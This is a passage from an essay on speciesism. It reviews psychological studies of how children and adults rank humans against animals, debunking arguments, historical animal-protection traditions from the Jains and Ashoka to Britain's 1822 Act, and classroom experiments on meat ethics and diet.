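One reading is that children start out fairly impartial and adults teach them a prejudice. Wilks et al. lean towards this, and suggest that adolescents absorb from society the idea that humans are special. Everyday language could be one source. In *Speciesism in everyday language*, Leach, Kitchin and colleagues (2022) trained computer models on billions of English words from conversations, films, books and websites. The models place words close together if they tend to appear in similar contexts. Words for humans were closer than words for many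 animals to words expressing concern and value, such as "care" and "important". But English speakers mostly talk about people, and topics such as jobs, illnesses and birthdays bring up those words, so a society that valued animals highly might show some of the same pattern.

The other reading is that young children haven't yet learned why a human death is usually worse. The children rated the intelligence and feelings of humans, dogs and pigs much as adults did. But a six-year-old can know that people are cleverer than dogs without understanding what an adult loses by dying, or how the death affects the family. Children learn many sound moral ideas late, so learning this one late doesn't make it a prejudice.

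Caviola et al. (2025), in *Becoming speciesist*, varied species and intelligence independently to separate the two readings. They gave children and adults in the United States and Spain dilemmas about humans and monkeys with different levels of cognitive capacity. They concluded that the children were less speciesist than the adults, but they couldn't rule out that people also give intelligence more weight as they grow up. Both readings may therefore be partly right.

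Neither study followed children as they grew up. Wilks et al. had expected the priority to strengthen with age, but found no significant trend between ages 5 and 9, so most of the change must happen later. The change may also happen differently elsewhere, since the children in the 2021 study were mostly white and from cities. Those who regularly spent time with dogs valued dogs more. Children who help slaughter their family's goats, for example, might answer more like adults.

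### Eating the animals

Most people care about animals and also eat them. Psychologists call this conflict the *meat paradox*. People can reduce the discomfort it causes by no longer eating animals. They can also decide that animals matter less, that animals feel less, or that the ones they eat have had good lives.

The psychologists Bastian and Loughnan have studied how people deny that the animals they eat have minds. Similarly, in the first vaccine study, the more strongly people ranked humans above animals, the less they thought animals in general could suffer (a correlation of −0.40). Those who ranked humans higher also thought that humans suffered somewhat less (−0.24), so part of the link may be a general tendency to play down suffering. Most Americans tell pollsters that farmed animals feel pain much as humans do, so more of them probably reduce their discomfort about eating meat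 by believing that their own meat comes from humane farms than by denying that animals have minds.

These correlations can't show whether eating meat changes what people think of animals. Kahane and Caviola cite better evidence from the philosopher François Jaquet. Meat eaters who read ethical arguments for vegetarianism endorsed speciesist beliefs more strongly than those who read health arguments for it. On Jaquet's interpretation, the ethical arguments made them uncomfortable about eating meat, and they relieved the discomfort by valuing animals less.

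People who disagree with an ethical argument about animals may state their views more firmly because the argument challenges those views, rather than to defend eating meat. An argument about cholesterol doesn't challenge their views about animals. One way to compare the explanations would be to give the same ethical arguments to people who disagree with them but don't eat meat.

Hopster adds two objections. First, Jaquet's definition of speciesism covers anyone who believes humans differ from animals in some way that matters morally. Almost every ethicist believes that, including Singer, who thinks death is usually worse for humans. Second, Jaquet's conclusion depends on meat being the *main* reason people endorse speciesism, and his evidence doesn't show that it is.

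The vaccine study suggests that excusing meat-eating isn't the main reason people put humans first. Killing pigs scored 2.00 points higher than killing humans, while killing dogs scored 1.50 points higher and killing pandas 1.48. Hardly any Americans eat dogs or pandas, so about three quarters of the gap remains for animals they don't need to excuse eating. Meat would explain more than this comparison suggests if people excuse eating pigs by deciding that all animals matter less, but they would then have to value their own pets less too.

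Kahane and Caviola think discomfort about meat may also explain the difference between children and adults. As children learn where meat comes from, they may find it easier to lower their opinion of animals than to stop eating them. This is plausible, and we could test it by comparing teenagers in vegetarian families with other teenagers.

### The debunking argument

Some philosophers think that these causes discredit the priority people give to humans. This is a *debunking argument*, which tries to weaken the support for a belief by showing that its cause has nothing to do with its truth. Hopster gives the example of disgust, which evolved to protect us from bad food and parasites. If someone condemns a practice only because it disgusts her, her disgust is poor evidence that the practice is wrong.

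Kahane and Caviola set out the strongest version of the argument against the human priority roughly as follows:

1. People's intuitions that humans come first reflect concern for mere species membership, and come from group self-interest, a liking for dominance and discomfort about eating meat.
2. Species membership and power are irrelevant to moral status, and self-interest and discomfort are unlikely to lead people to the moral truth.
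3. So the intuitions no longer give the human priority the support that common intuitions normally provide.

They reject this version because the first premise is premature and too strong. Many things influence how people rank humans and animals, and some, such as beliefs about intelligence, may be morally relevant. They accept the qualified conclusion that biases exaggerate the difference in status between humans and animals, and that without those biases it would be "considerably smaller".

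This would support Shelly Kagan, who thinks animals count in the same way as humans but less. He also thinks people are catastrophically wrong about how much less, and calls the result a moral horror. His critics point out that such a hierarchy could still rank animals very low. Kahane and Caviola reply that we can keep the hierarchy, which has wide intuitive support, while distrusting the size of the gap.

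They don't discuss a problem with the second premise, that species membership is irrelevant to moral status. Williams denied exactly this, so an argument that assumes it can't persuade anyone who agrees with him. The claim about self-interest doesn't have this problem, since almost everyone distrusts a judge who profits from the verdict. But a surgeon who earns more by operating may still be right that you need an operation, so her interest is a reason to get a second opinion rather than to assume that you are healthy.

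We also can't work out how much to correct for this bias. Anna might learn that her liking for cheap eggs has lowered her opinion of hens and still not know whether to count a hen's pain as a tenth of a person's or a thousandth.

People might also keep putting humans first after learning where that priority came from. If Anna discovered that she thought little of pigs only because she liked bacon, she might be embarrassed and change her mind. But someone who favours humans out of loyalty already knows the reason, and may be no more troubled by it than a father who learns that he loves his daughter because she is his.

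### Cute animals and talking fish

Concern for animals has some dubious causes too. *Ethics and Care* argues that people care most about animals that resemble us, and readily attribute human intentions and emotions to them. It mentions the film *Finding Nemo*, in which a clownfish crosses the ocean to rescue his son. If they were real clownfish, the father would have become female after the mother died, and Nemo would have become the new breeding male. A viewer who feels for fish because of Nemo's father is responding to human traits that the film gave him.

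A defender of the human priority could therefore use the debunking argument against concern for animals, saying that it comes from cute faces and children's stories, which aren't good guides to moral status, and so deserves no special trust. This argument is strongest against the children's answers. As Wilks et al. point out, children in cities mostly meet animals in a very positive and humanlike form, and often know nothing about farms. They may have learned a prejudice in favour of pigs from picture books, even if adults have learned one against them.

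Cuteness explains well why people prefer some animals to others. It may be why pandas got slightly more protection than pigs in the vaccine study, which is no reason to think that pandas matter more. Cuteness explains less well why people object to animal suffering at all. Of the farming practices that Faunalytics described, Americans most often rejected battery cages, though few people find adult hens cute or humanlike.

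People may care about animals because they evolved to respond to crying infants and the response misfires when an animal cries. But the same explanation would apply to concern for strangers on other continents, whom our ancestors also had no reason to help, and few people would accept that it discredits that concern.

Kagan objects that Singer also relies on an intuition, that the capacity to feel is what matters, so speciesists seem equally entitled to theirs. Hopster answers that the two intuitions may not be equally reliable, because the speciesist one benefits the people who hold it. He is right, but only partly, since people can also gain by appearing kind to animals. Still, someone answering a questionnaire alone gains little by appearing kind, while nearly everybody benefits from cheap meat and medical research.

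The first debunking argument is a reason to give hens and pigs more weight against humans than most people do. The second is a reason to reduce the extra weight people give dogs and pandas over hens and pigs. Someone who partly accepted both might end up caring more about Anna's hens without caring any more about her dog.

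## How concern for animals has varied between societies and over time

People in India and the Greek world were arguing against hurting animals about 2,000 years ago or more, using arguments a modern campaigner would recognise. This suggests that people don't care about animals mainly because of pets and picture books. If they did, such concern would be recent and found mostly in rich cities.

### Traditions that protected animals

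The Jains, who follow an ancient Indian religion, make non-injury (*ahimsa*) their first duty. The *Acaranga Sutra*, one of their oldest scriptures and traditionally dated to the fifth century BC, defends this duty with an argument that needs no religious premise. In Jacobi's 1884 translation, rival teachers claim that there is nothing wrong with killing or tormenting living beings. The Jains ask each of them whether he finds pain pleasant or unpleasant. If he answers honestly, they point out that "for all sorts of living beings pain is unpleasant".

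Jain monks took this principle very far. In the vow translated in Jacobi's *Jaina Sutras 01 Acharang Sutra and Kalpa Sutra*, a monk promises not to kill any living being, cause others to kill or consent to killing. Another rule Jacobi translates requires him to inspect his food and drink so that he doesn't swallow anything alive. Lay Jains take milder vows, but 92% called themselves vegetarian in a Pew survey of India published in 2021.

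Buddhists also undertake not to kill, and their scriptures defend the rule in a similar way. Buddharakkhita's *Dandavagga*, a translated chapter of the Dhammapada, explains that all beings fear death: "Putting oneself in the place of another, one should not kill". But early Buddhist monks, who begged for their food, could eat meat unless they saw, heard or suspected that someone had killed the animal for them. Supermarket meat would pass that test, since nobody kills a chicken for a particular shopper. The *Kural*, an old Tamil collection of couplets that several religions claim, objects that nobody would sell meat if nobody ate it. In the chapter that Standard Ebooks publishes as *Non-Killing*, it ranks not killing above telling the truth.

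Hindu texts are more divided. The law code of Manu, roughly 2,000 years old, advises against meat because getting it means injuring living creatures. The same chapter permits killing for sacrifice and says eating meat is no sin, though "abstention brings great rewards". In the Pew survey, 44% of Hindus called themselves vegetarian. But vegetarianism has long been a mark of purity and high caste, so we can't assume they all care about animals.

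Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BC, tried to make non-injury government policy. Dhammika's *Edicts of King Asoka* translates the orders he had carved on rocks and pillars. Ashoka provided medical treatment for animals as well as people, and had wells dug and trees planted along the roads for both. His cooks had once killed "hundreds of thousands" of animals a day, but later killed only two peacocks and occasionally a deer. He protected parrots, bats, queen ants and nursing sows, and forbade people to castrate cocks or feed one animal to another.

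Ashoka's general protection of four-footed animals covered only those that were "neither useful nor edible", a large exception similar to the one for farming in American cruelty laws. Translators disagree about how far his ban on slaughter extended. Dhammika applies it to the king's whole domain, while the version in Fordham University's *The Rock Edicts, c. 257 BCE* forbids only animal sacrifice in the capital. The narrower reading seems more likely, because a king who had already banned all slaughter would not have needed a list of protected species. Ashoka reported that his regulations had achieved little and persuasion much more. He may have exaggerated the success of persuasion, as kings tend to do with their achievements, but he had no obvious reason to belittle his own laws.

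Some Asian vegetarians very likely valued animals for their own sake. The philosophers Buchanan and Powell doubt this in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, and suggest that the vegetarians gave up meat to escape the cycle of rebirth. Many probably did hope for a better rebirth, but they may also have cared about animals, just as a Christian who gives to the poor in the hope of heaven may also care about the poor. The Jain and Buddhist arguments start from what the victim feels, and digging wells for cattle goes beyond what is needed to avoid killing them.

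In the Greek world, a few philosophers defended animals, rather than whole communities. Plutarch, writing around AD 100, complained that "for the sake of a little flesh" we deprive animals of the sun, the light and the life they were born to. He also said he would never sell an ox that had grown old working for him. In the third century, Porphyry wrote *On Abstinence from Killing Animals* to a friend who had gone back to eating meat. He argued that animals are partly rational and that we therefore owe them justice. But he addressed his advice to philosophers and excused soldiers, athletes and others with active lives.

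### Traditions that limited or denied concern

Most Greeks sacrificed animals and ate the meat, and Aristotle gave them a justification. In the *Politics* he wrote that plants exist for animals and "the other animals exist for the sake of man". Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, adopted this view and added that God had intended it. He explained the Bible's rules against cruelty to animals as a way to stop people from becoming cruel to each other, and Kant later made a similar argument.

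Aristotle thought that animals feel pleasure and pain, and Aquinas thought that their pain could move us to pity. Both men disagreed with the Jains about what this pain implies for how people should treat animals.

René Descartes, in the seventeenth century, is commonly read as denying that animals feel pain. He compared them to clocks and held that they have no thought. Some scholars dispute the common reading, because he told the English philosopher Henry More in a letter that he did not deny animals sensation, so far as it depends on a bodily organ. In the same letter he wrote that his view clears people of any suspicion of crime when they eat or kill animals. This reassurance makes little sense unless animals' suffering would otherwise count against us. Some of his followers took the denial of pain literally. A secretary at Port-Royal, a French religious community, recalled that followers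 there beat dogs and laughed at anyone who pitied the animals.

New information could refute Descartes as commonly read, but not Aristotle, who already knew that animals feel pain.

People in very different societies have found the argument from shared suffering persuasive, but outside groups such as the Jains, only a minority acted on it consistently. Some concern for animals recurs across these societies, along with much disagreement about how much people should give up for animals.

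### From bull-baiting to the 1822 Act

For centuries the English paid to watch dogs attack a tethered bull or bear. Some early opponents objected for reasons other than the animals' suffering. The historian Thomas Macaulay joked that the Puritans hated bear-baiting because it gave pleasure to the spectators, rather than because it gave pain to the bear. But Puritan Massachusetts forbade cruelty to domestic animals in 1641, long before the British Parliament did.

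In a footnote published in 1789, Jeremy Bentham wrote that the test for moral status is "Can they suffer?" rather than whether animals can reason or talk. He compared the position of animals with that of slaves and hoped that animals would one day gain rights. He also noted that Hindu and Muslim law had paid some attention to animals' interests. But he defended eating meat, arguing that animals don't dread their deaths and that a butcher can kill them more quickly than they would die in the wild.

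In 1800 the House of Commons defeated a bill against bull-baiting by two votes. Its leading opponent, the minister William Windham, thought it unfair for gentlemen who hunted foxes to take away a poor man's sport. When Lord Erskine proposed a wider cruelty law in 1809, Windham said its true purpose was "harassing and oppressing certain classes among the lower orders". Others thought the subject beneath Parliament's dignity. In 1821 members laughed at a suggestion that the law should protect donkeys.

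The next year Parliament passed a bill introduced by Richard Martin, an Irish MP. It set a fine of up to £5 for cruelly beating or ill-treating a horse, cow, sheep or similar animal. The courts held that the Act did not cover bulls, so bull-baiting remained legal until Parliament banned it in 1835. Windham had been right about who would be punished. Many of the people prosecuted were carters and drovers, while fox-hunting with dogs remained legal in England until 2005.

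### The expanding circle

The Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky thought changes like these were part of a pattern. In 1869 he described moral concern as a circle that first includes the family, then a class, a nation and all humanity, until finally "its influence is felt in the dealings of man with the animal world". Peter Singer used this passage as the epigraph to *The Expanding Circle* (1981), in which he tries to explain why the circle grows.

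In Singer's account, evolution gave our ancestors some concern for relatives and for anyone likely to return a favour. They also lived in groups and had to justify their conduct to each other. Appeals to self-interest wouldn't persuade others, so they had to give reasons others could accept, which meant treating their own interests as no more important than their neighbours'. Once people reason this way within the tribe, they find it hard to say why concern should end at its border. Singer thinks the species border is no easier to defend, and that concern should extend to all sentient beings. He compares reasoning to an escalator because it can take people further than they meant to go.

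In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker gave reasoning a large role in widening moral concern, alongside other causes, including trade, effective government, and the reading and travel that show people how life looks to others. He cited the end of baiting, a decline in hunting, stricter rules for laboratories and more vegetarians as evidence that this concern has extended to animals. He was more cautious than Singer about the future, expecting animals to be treated better but doubting that people would lose their appetite for meat.

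### Who dropped out of the circle

The essayist Gwern objects in *The Narrowing Circle* that this history includes only the beings people began to care about and leaves out those they stopped caring about. Ancient people honoured their gods' wishes and filled their temples with gifts. They also left food for their dead and tended their graves, while most people today can't name their great-grandparents. Snakes were once among the most common sacred animals, and they lost whatever protection this gave them when people stopped treating them as sacred.

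Most of these cases don't show that people's values narrowed. C. S. Lewis, whom Gwern quotes, pointed out that we don't execute witches because we don't believe in them, and that a man who stops setting mousetraps because he thinks he has no mice is not being humane. Likewise, someone who cares about every being with interests will stop caring about Apollo once she decides he doesn't exist. Reflection ought to produce losses of this kind. The snakes were real, but if people spared them only for a god's sake, they hadn't cared about the snakes themselves in the first place.

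Gwern's example of prisoners is more worrying. He quotes an estimate that at least 50,000 American men are in solitary confinement on any given day. Nobody doubts that these men exist or that they suffer, and they are human, yet they get little sympathy. If people can care so little about them, we shouldn't assume that moral concern will keep expanding to include hens.

Gwern also asks why, if we can foresee moral progress, we haven't already made it, just as someone who knows that a coin will land tails should stop guessing heads. One answer is that people can see what an argument implies and not want to follow it. In Gwern's example, Thomas Jefferson saw that slavery would end but kept his slaves.

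Another problem is that we judge earlier societies by the values we ended up with. Suppose a society's concern for animals rises or falls by one point each generation, at the toss of a coin. Its members will typically differ from their parents' generation by one point, from the generation four back by two and from the generation nine back by three, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. When they look back, they will see their ancestors gradually coming to resemble them, and they may call this progress even though the changes were random. Such drift was as likely to make the British crueller as kinder, so it doesn't explain much about a long run of changes in one direction. But it means that a society's growing resemblance to ours isn't evidence that it was improving.

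Factory farming is the strongest evidence against the thesis, if the thesis is about how we treat animals. By the United Nations' estimates, people slaughtered about eight billion land animals in 1961 and now slaughter more than 80 billion a year, while the human population has less than tripled. Most of the increase is in chickens, which farmers have mostly moved indoors. This shows that sympathy for animals can spread for decades while their suffering increases enormously. People didn't necessarily come to care less, since farmers began confining hens to save money and most shoppers never saw it happen.

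### When inclusion grows and when it reverses

Buchanan and Powell's explanation of when the circle expands differs from Singer's. Some water fleas grow spines and a helmet if they detect predators while developing, and save the energy if they don't. Buchanan and Powell think moral exclusion works similarly. People become hostile to outsiders if they grow up among signs that outsiders are dangerous, such as infectious disease, violent competition for resources and a lack of institutions for peaceful trade. Without those signs, concern for outsiders can develop, though it also needs other things, such as literacy, free expression and good arguments.

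Inclusive morality is therefore a "luxury good", which spreads widely only where people are fairly rich and safe. One piece of evidence is that, in an experiment where people decided how to divide money with a stranger, those in societies with developed markets made much fairer offers than those in societies without them. According to Buchanan and Powell, inclusion can also reverse when the threats return, or when a leader persuades enough people that they have. Their examples include Nazi propaganda that portrayed Jews as plague-carrying rats.

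They treat animal welfare as an encouraging case of inclusion because people who were not themselves victims pushed for reform. Campaigners showed films of farms and laboratories, spread scientific findings about animal pain and pointed out inconsistencies in people's beliefs. Legal reform began mainly in countries that were getting richer, as the theory predicts. But Ashoka protected animals by law in a society that was very poor by modern standards, so wealth can't be necessary for such laws.

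The theory also fits animals less well than it fits foreigners. Hens don't compete with us or threaten to invade, as foreigners sometimes do, and all of Buchanan and Powell's examples of reversal involve groups of people. Concern for animals also doesn't have to rise and fall with concern for humans. The Nazi government passed a strict animal protection law in 1933, the year it came to power.

Hardship is probably a bigger danger to animals than fear is. During the siege of Paris in 1870, hungry residents ate dogs, cats and two elephants from the zoo. Their values may not have changed, since a starving person may eat a dog with great regret. Prosperity can also harm animals, because it lets people eat more chicken even as it gives them more freedom to worry about hens.

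### What drove the ban on baiting?

Past changes in concern for animals can help us predict what people would value on reflection, but only if they came from something that reflection involves, such as learning facts or reasoning better. If the British became kinder to bulls because kindness was fashionable, a change of fashion could reverse it. If they became kinder because they were richer, the change would show how wealth affects people's values, and reflection may affect them differently.

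The ban on baiting had little to do with new information about what bulls feel. Windham never claimed that bulls feel nothing, and anyone who had been to a baiting knew that they feel pain.

Fashion explains more of the change in concern for animals than better reasoning does. The British Parliament banned bull-baiting, a sport of the poor, in 1835, but did not ban fox hunting, a sport of its own members, until 2004. Foxes presumably suffered too, so better reasoning would have led Parliament to ban both sports or explain the difference. Opponents of the hunting ban called it an attack on the upper classes, so snobbery may have influenced both bans.

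Wealth doesn't directly explain why baiting in particular ended, since giving it up had never been expensive. Wealth may have contributed indirectly, by moving people into towns where they no longer handled livestock.

Reasoning probably did contribute. Many reformers, including William Wilberforce, also campaigned against slavery and were used to arguing that a difference between victims doesn't excuse cruelty. After 1822 Parliament extended protection to bulls and dogs, then to animals in laboratories and eventually to foxes, which is where Bentham's question leads. The Jains had reached a stricter conclusion by a similar argument, without Britain's wealth or its fashions. Windham's best point, that hunting was just as cruel as baiting, became an argument against hunting, and hardly anyone who hears it now wants baiting brought back.

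This history moderately supports the forecast that people would, on reflection, object to hurting animals for fun. It is much weaker evidence about Anna's eggs. The British lost only a form of entertainment when they gave up baiting, while most of the exceptions that Ashoka and Parliament made were for animals that people wanted to eat, work or hunt.

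## What happens when people reflect

Nobody has reflected with full information and unlimited patience, so we can't observe what people would value if they did. But students, citizens and philosophers have spent time thinking about animals, and we can see what they concluded. This is only partial evidence about reflective values, because someone who changes her mind after an hour of discussion might change it back after a hundred hours.

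A good test would present strong arguments on both sides, because a clever speaker can sway most people when nobody answers her. It would last weeks rather than minutes, and it would include a control group of similar people who thought about something else, since opinions about meat also change for unrelated reasons. It would record what people do as well as what they say, in case they just give the answer their teacher wants. Behaviour isn't a direct measure of reflective values, but if a change of opinion never affected anyone's behaviour, we would start to doubt that it was sincere.

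No study meets all four conditions, though two trials at a Californian university come fairly close.

### A week of meat ethics

Before the study reported in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020), Peter Singer and Bradford Cokelet expected students who studied the ethics of meat to buy less of it. Eric Schwitzgebel, who had spent years finding that ethics professors behave no better than their colleagues, expected no detectable difference.

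In 2017, researchers ran an experiment with 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat and the rest studied the ethics of giving to charity. Students didn't know their group's topic when they signed up. In the spring, the researchers slowly raised the limit on each group from 5 places to 25, which spread students between paired groups almost at random. They couldn't do this in the autumn, so those groups may have differed from the start.

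The meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering that factory farms cause. They then discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from farms, and a third of those who later answered the questionnaire said they had watched all of it.

In an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, 43% of respondents from the meat groups agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those from the charity groups. The difference in plans was smaller, with 42% of respondents from the meat groups and 37% from the charity groups intending to choose vegetarian or non-factory-farmed food when they could.

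The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, who didn't know that anyone was studying their purchases. The researchers focused mainly on purchases of at least $4.99, the price of a cheeseburger, because few cheaper items contain meat. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. Many students seem to have cut back a little, and only one clearly became a vegetarian.

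The charity groups had read an article by Singer arguing that people should give their money to effective charities instead of spending it on luxuries. Afterwards they were less inclined to give up luxuries than the students who had read about meat. So students were evidently willing to disagree with a forceful article they had just read and discussed for an hour. The argument about meat may have persuaded the students who read it because it appealed to something they already cared about, or just because it called for a smaller sacrifice.

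The trial's main weakness was a lack of balance in the teaching. Students had no reading that defended eating meat, although the teaching assistants were supposed to raise objections. The assistants chose their own topics, and everyone who taught the meat groups was a vegetarian. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% among one assistant's students to 59% among another's. Only nine assistants taught the topic, so a few especially persuasive ones could have produced much of the result.

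A second measure of behaviour showed no difference between the groups. Each student received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with a good vegan menu, and in each group 10% of those who used it bought a meal without meat. But only a third of the students used their vouchers, too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points.

### The argument or the film?

Scientific American reported that Schwitzgebel suspected the students had responded mainly to social influence, such as learning that a classmate or teacher was a vegetarian, and least of all to rational argument. His co-authors thought reason might have played a larger role. If students gave up eggs because their teacher was charming, we would learn little from the trial about what they would value after reasoning well.

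*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a second trial, which tested some of these explanations. In 2019, 730 students read the same article and discussed it in class. About half of them also saw the film at the start of the class. The others had a longer discussion, which their teachers tried to keep unemotional. Most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians this time.

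The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35% to 51% among students who saw the film and from 37% to 56% among those who didn't. The questionnaires had no control group of untaught students, but the first trial had one and found a similar effect.

The film may have mattered more for what students bought. The comparison group in this table for 2019 consists of 226 students who weren't taking any of the courses:

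| Purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: meat ethics | 52% | 45% |
| 2017: charity ethics | 52% | 52% |
| 2019: meat ethics with film | 51% | 37% |
| 2019: meat ethics without film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019: comparison group | 52% | 53% |

In 2019 the fall was about 15 percentage points with the film and 3 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time if purchases were independent, but they aren't, because a student who loves burgers buys many of them. The researchers also had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught. When they counted purchases of any price, the share with meat fell from 30% to 21% with the film and from 30% to 25% without it. The fall without the film was only just statistically significant.

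Reading and discussion probably changed what students bought even without the film, but the evidence for this is weak. There is much stronger evidence that they changed students' opinions.

Meat purchases also fell without a vegetarian teacher. The share of purchases with meat fell from 28% to 23% among students whose teachers ate meat, and from 30% to 23% among those with vegetarian teachers. Other kinds of social influence clearly remained. At the end of the class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall 39% did, but the share ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

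Changes of opinion also explain little of the change in purchases. After the class, 20% of purchases by students who called factory-farmed meat unethical contained meat, compared with 26% for those who didn't. The class had raised the share of students with that opinion by 17 points. If holding the opinion reduces the share of purchases with meat by 6 points, the change in opinion would have reduced the overall share by about one point (17% of 6), but it fell by nearly seven.

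One explanation is that the class got some students to act on values they already had. A student who had always disapproved of factory farming might start ordering the bean burrito without changing her answer to the questionnaire. If so, we can learn as much from the trials about the gap between the values people state and the values they act on as about how reflection changes values.

### How long it lasts

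In the first trial, the effect showed no sign of fading over several weeks. The second was meant to look for effects after a year or more, but the pandemic closed the campus restaurants.

The economists Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante followed 215 students at Occidental College in Los Angeles. Students in half of the classes heard a talk of about 55 minutes on meat's effects on the climate and on health. Schwitzgebel and colleagues, describing the early results, say that the share of these students' meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. But the economists' longer analysis, published in 2023, reported a fall of 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal over three years. The talk was not about animals, so the study shows only that an hour in a classroom can have a lasting effect on diet.

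A pledge had a less lasting effect on French students in *The "Eat Less Meat" one-month challenge* (2025). During the month, those who had promised to eat less meat cut back more than the control group. Three months later, both groups were still eating less meat than before the trial, but the difference between them had disappeared. Just taking part in a study about meat may have made people think about it.

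### Most persuasion hardly changes what people eat

A few successful trials can mislead, because similar trials may have failed. In *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) combined the results of 41 studies with about 87,000 participants. They included only randomised trials that measured what people ate at least a day after the intervention began, and excluded very small trials. The 112 interventions ranged from leaflets and lectures to rearranged menus.

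On average, the interventions reduced consumption by 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12). If half of all meals contained meat, an effect this small would be a fall of about 3.5 percentage points in the share of meals with meat, because scoring each meal 1 with meat and 0 without gives a standard deviation of 0.5. Appeals to animal welfare had an average effect of 0.03, or 1.5 points, compared with 0.08 for appeals to health and 0.09 for appeals to the environment.

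Even these figures may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. After correcting for this, Green and colleagues estimated the overall effect at 0.01, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Weaker studies also gave more encouraging results. When Green and colleagues added 22 studies that had narrowly missed their standards, the average rose to 0.20.

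Earlier reviews, including *Interventions to reduce meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021), had reached more hopeful conclusions. But many of the studies they covered measured attitudes or intentions instead of meals, and people's attitudes and intentions can differ from what they eat. *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) tested a film that gave health, environmental and animal welfare reasons for eating fewer animal products. The film increased people's intention to cut back, but when the researchers took care not to signal which answers they wanted, viewers didn't report eating less.

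The fall of nearly 7 points in the first Riverside trial, relative to the control group, is an effect of about 0.13 by the same conversion as before. That is roughly four times the average for appeals to animal welfare. The difference may partly be luck, or reflect an unusually receptive group of students. But a ten-page article and an hour's discussion also involve much more thought than a leaflet, and someone who throws a leaflet away and keeps eating meat hasn't considered the argument and rejected it.

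The average also combines very different interventions and outcomes. *Can we do useful meta analysis* (2025), which discusses two expert reviews of the work by Green and colleagues, asks whether combining them is useful at all. Averaging the effects of menus, text messages and lectures is a reasonable way for a campaigner to estimate how easily diets change, but the result is poor evidence of what people would value after reasoning well.

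Some persuasion may have the opposite effect. In the comments on *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a summary of the research, Green reports that rigorous evaluations published by animal charities and similar groups found a small backlash on average. People may again be justifying eating meat by valuing animals less, or they may just dislike campaigners.

### Reason, emotion and the priority of humans

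Philosophers who oppose speciesism usually appeal to reason, and their opponents often accuse them of being sentimental. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, tested which of the two, reason or emotion, leads ordinary people to put humans first. They told some Americans to rely on emotion, because many people believe it leads to good decisions, and told others the same about reason. Participants then said which of two beings they would save, or how they would divide $100 between two charities:

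| | Told to use emotion | Told to use reason |
|---|---|---|
| Save a human, not a chimpanzee (1 to 7) | 5.97 | 6.42 |
| Save a dog, not a pig (1 to 7) | 6.15 | 5.23 |
| Given to humans rather than animals | $55 | $73 |
| Given to dogs rather than pigs | $74 | $63 |

A score of 4 means choosing to toss a coin. So people who were trying to be rational favoured humans over animals more strongly, but were less inclined to favour dogs over pigs. A third experiment, which added elephants and several more questions, found the same pattern.

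Caviola and Capraro's explanation is that people go by how much they *like* a being when they rely on emotion and by how much they think it *matters* when they rely on reason. In the charity experiment, participants liked animals about as much as humans but thought humans mattered considerably more. They liked dogs far more than pigs but thought dogs mattered only slightly more.

This explanation fits the answers well, but the instruction may not have made anyone reason. Participants could have given the answer they thought a rational person would give, and people probably don't picture a rational person saving the chimpanzee. Caviola and Capraro acknowledge this problem but reply that in another study, which gave no such instruction, people who said they had thought deliberatively also put humans first more strongly. That is only weak support, since people who put humans first may just like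 to think of themselves as rational.

The experimenters also removed participants who failed a check on the instructions, including 145 of 805 people in the first experiment. Removing that many could affect the results if some kinds of people found one instruction harder to follow than the other.

Even if the instruction worked, these people had no new facts or arguments, so they could only apply the beliefs they already held, including the belief that humans matter more. That is a small part of reflection, because someone reasoning well would also ask whether those beliefs were true. Caviola and Capraro suggest that future studies give people arguments against speciesism.

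The result for dogs and pigs is probably the better guide to longer reflection, because participants seem to have become more consistent. They saw little moral difference between the two animals, and they treated them more alike when they tried to be rational. If Anna did the same, she might care more about pigs or less about dogs. We can't tell which from this experiment, because participants had to choose between the two animals.

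### Why the results differ

At Riverside, reflection made people more critical of how we treat animals, but in Caviola and Capraro's experiments, people told to reason gave less to animals. Asking respondents to explain their answers also seemed to reduce support for banning slaughterhouses, though the two results were too uncertain to confirm this.

Most of the conflict comes from differences between the questions. The students considered whether factory farming causes too much suffering for the sake of a pleasant taste. The Americans who read the charity question considered whether humans or animals should come first. A person can consistently believe that humans should come first and that hens shouldn't live in cages. The slaughterhouse question was mainly about killing.

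People also had different information to reflect on. Students read about the suffering on farms in Rachels's article, which would be new to the many Americans who believe that the meat they buy comes from humane farms. People instructed to use reason were given no new information about chimpanzees. If reflection changes values mostly by correcting false beliefs, it should have a larger effect in the case of farms, because hardly anyone is mistaken about whether a chimpanzee is human.

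The studies also measured different kinds of change. In Riverside's classes, opinions changed by 14 to 17 points and purchases by less. Consumption hardly changed in most of the studies that Green and colleagues collected, many of which had no good measure of opinion. People's opinions can change more than their diets do, particularly if they already feel that one shopper can't do much.

Together, the experiments suggest that more reflection would turn more people against factory farming, but that most would still believe humans matter more than animals. The prediction about factory farming relies heavily on data from students in southern California who read only one side of the argument.

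### Citizens who hear both sides

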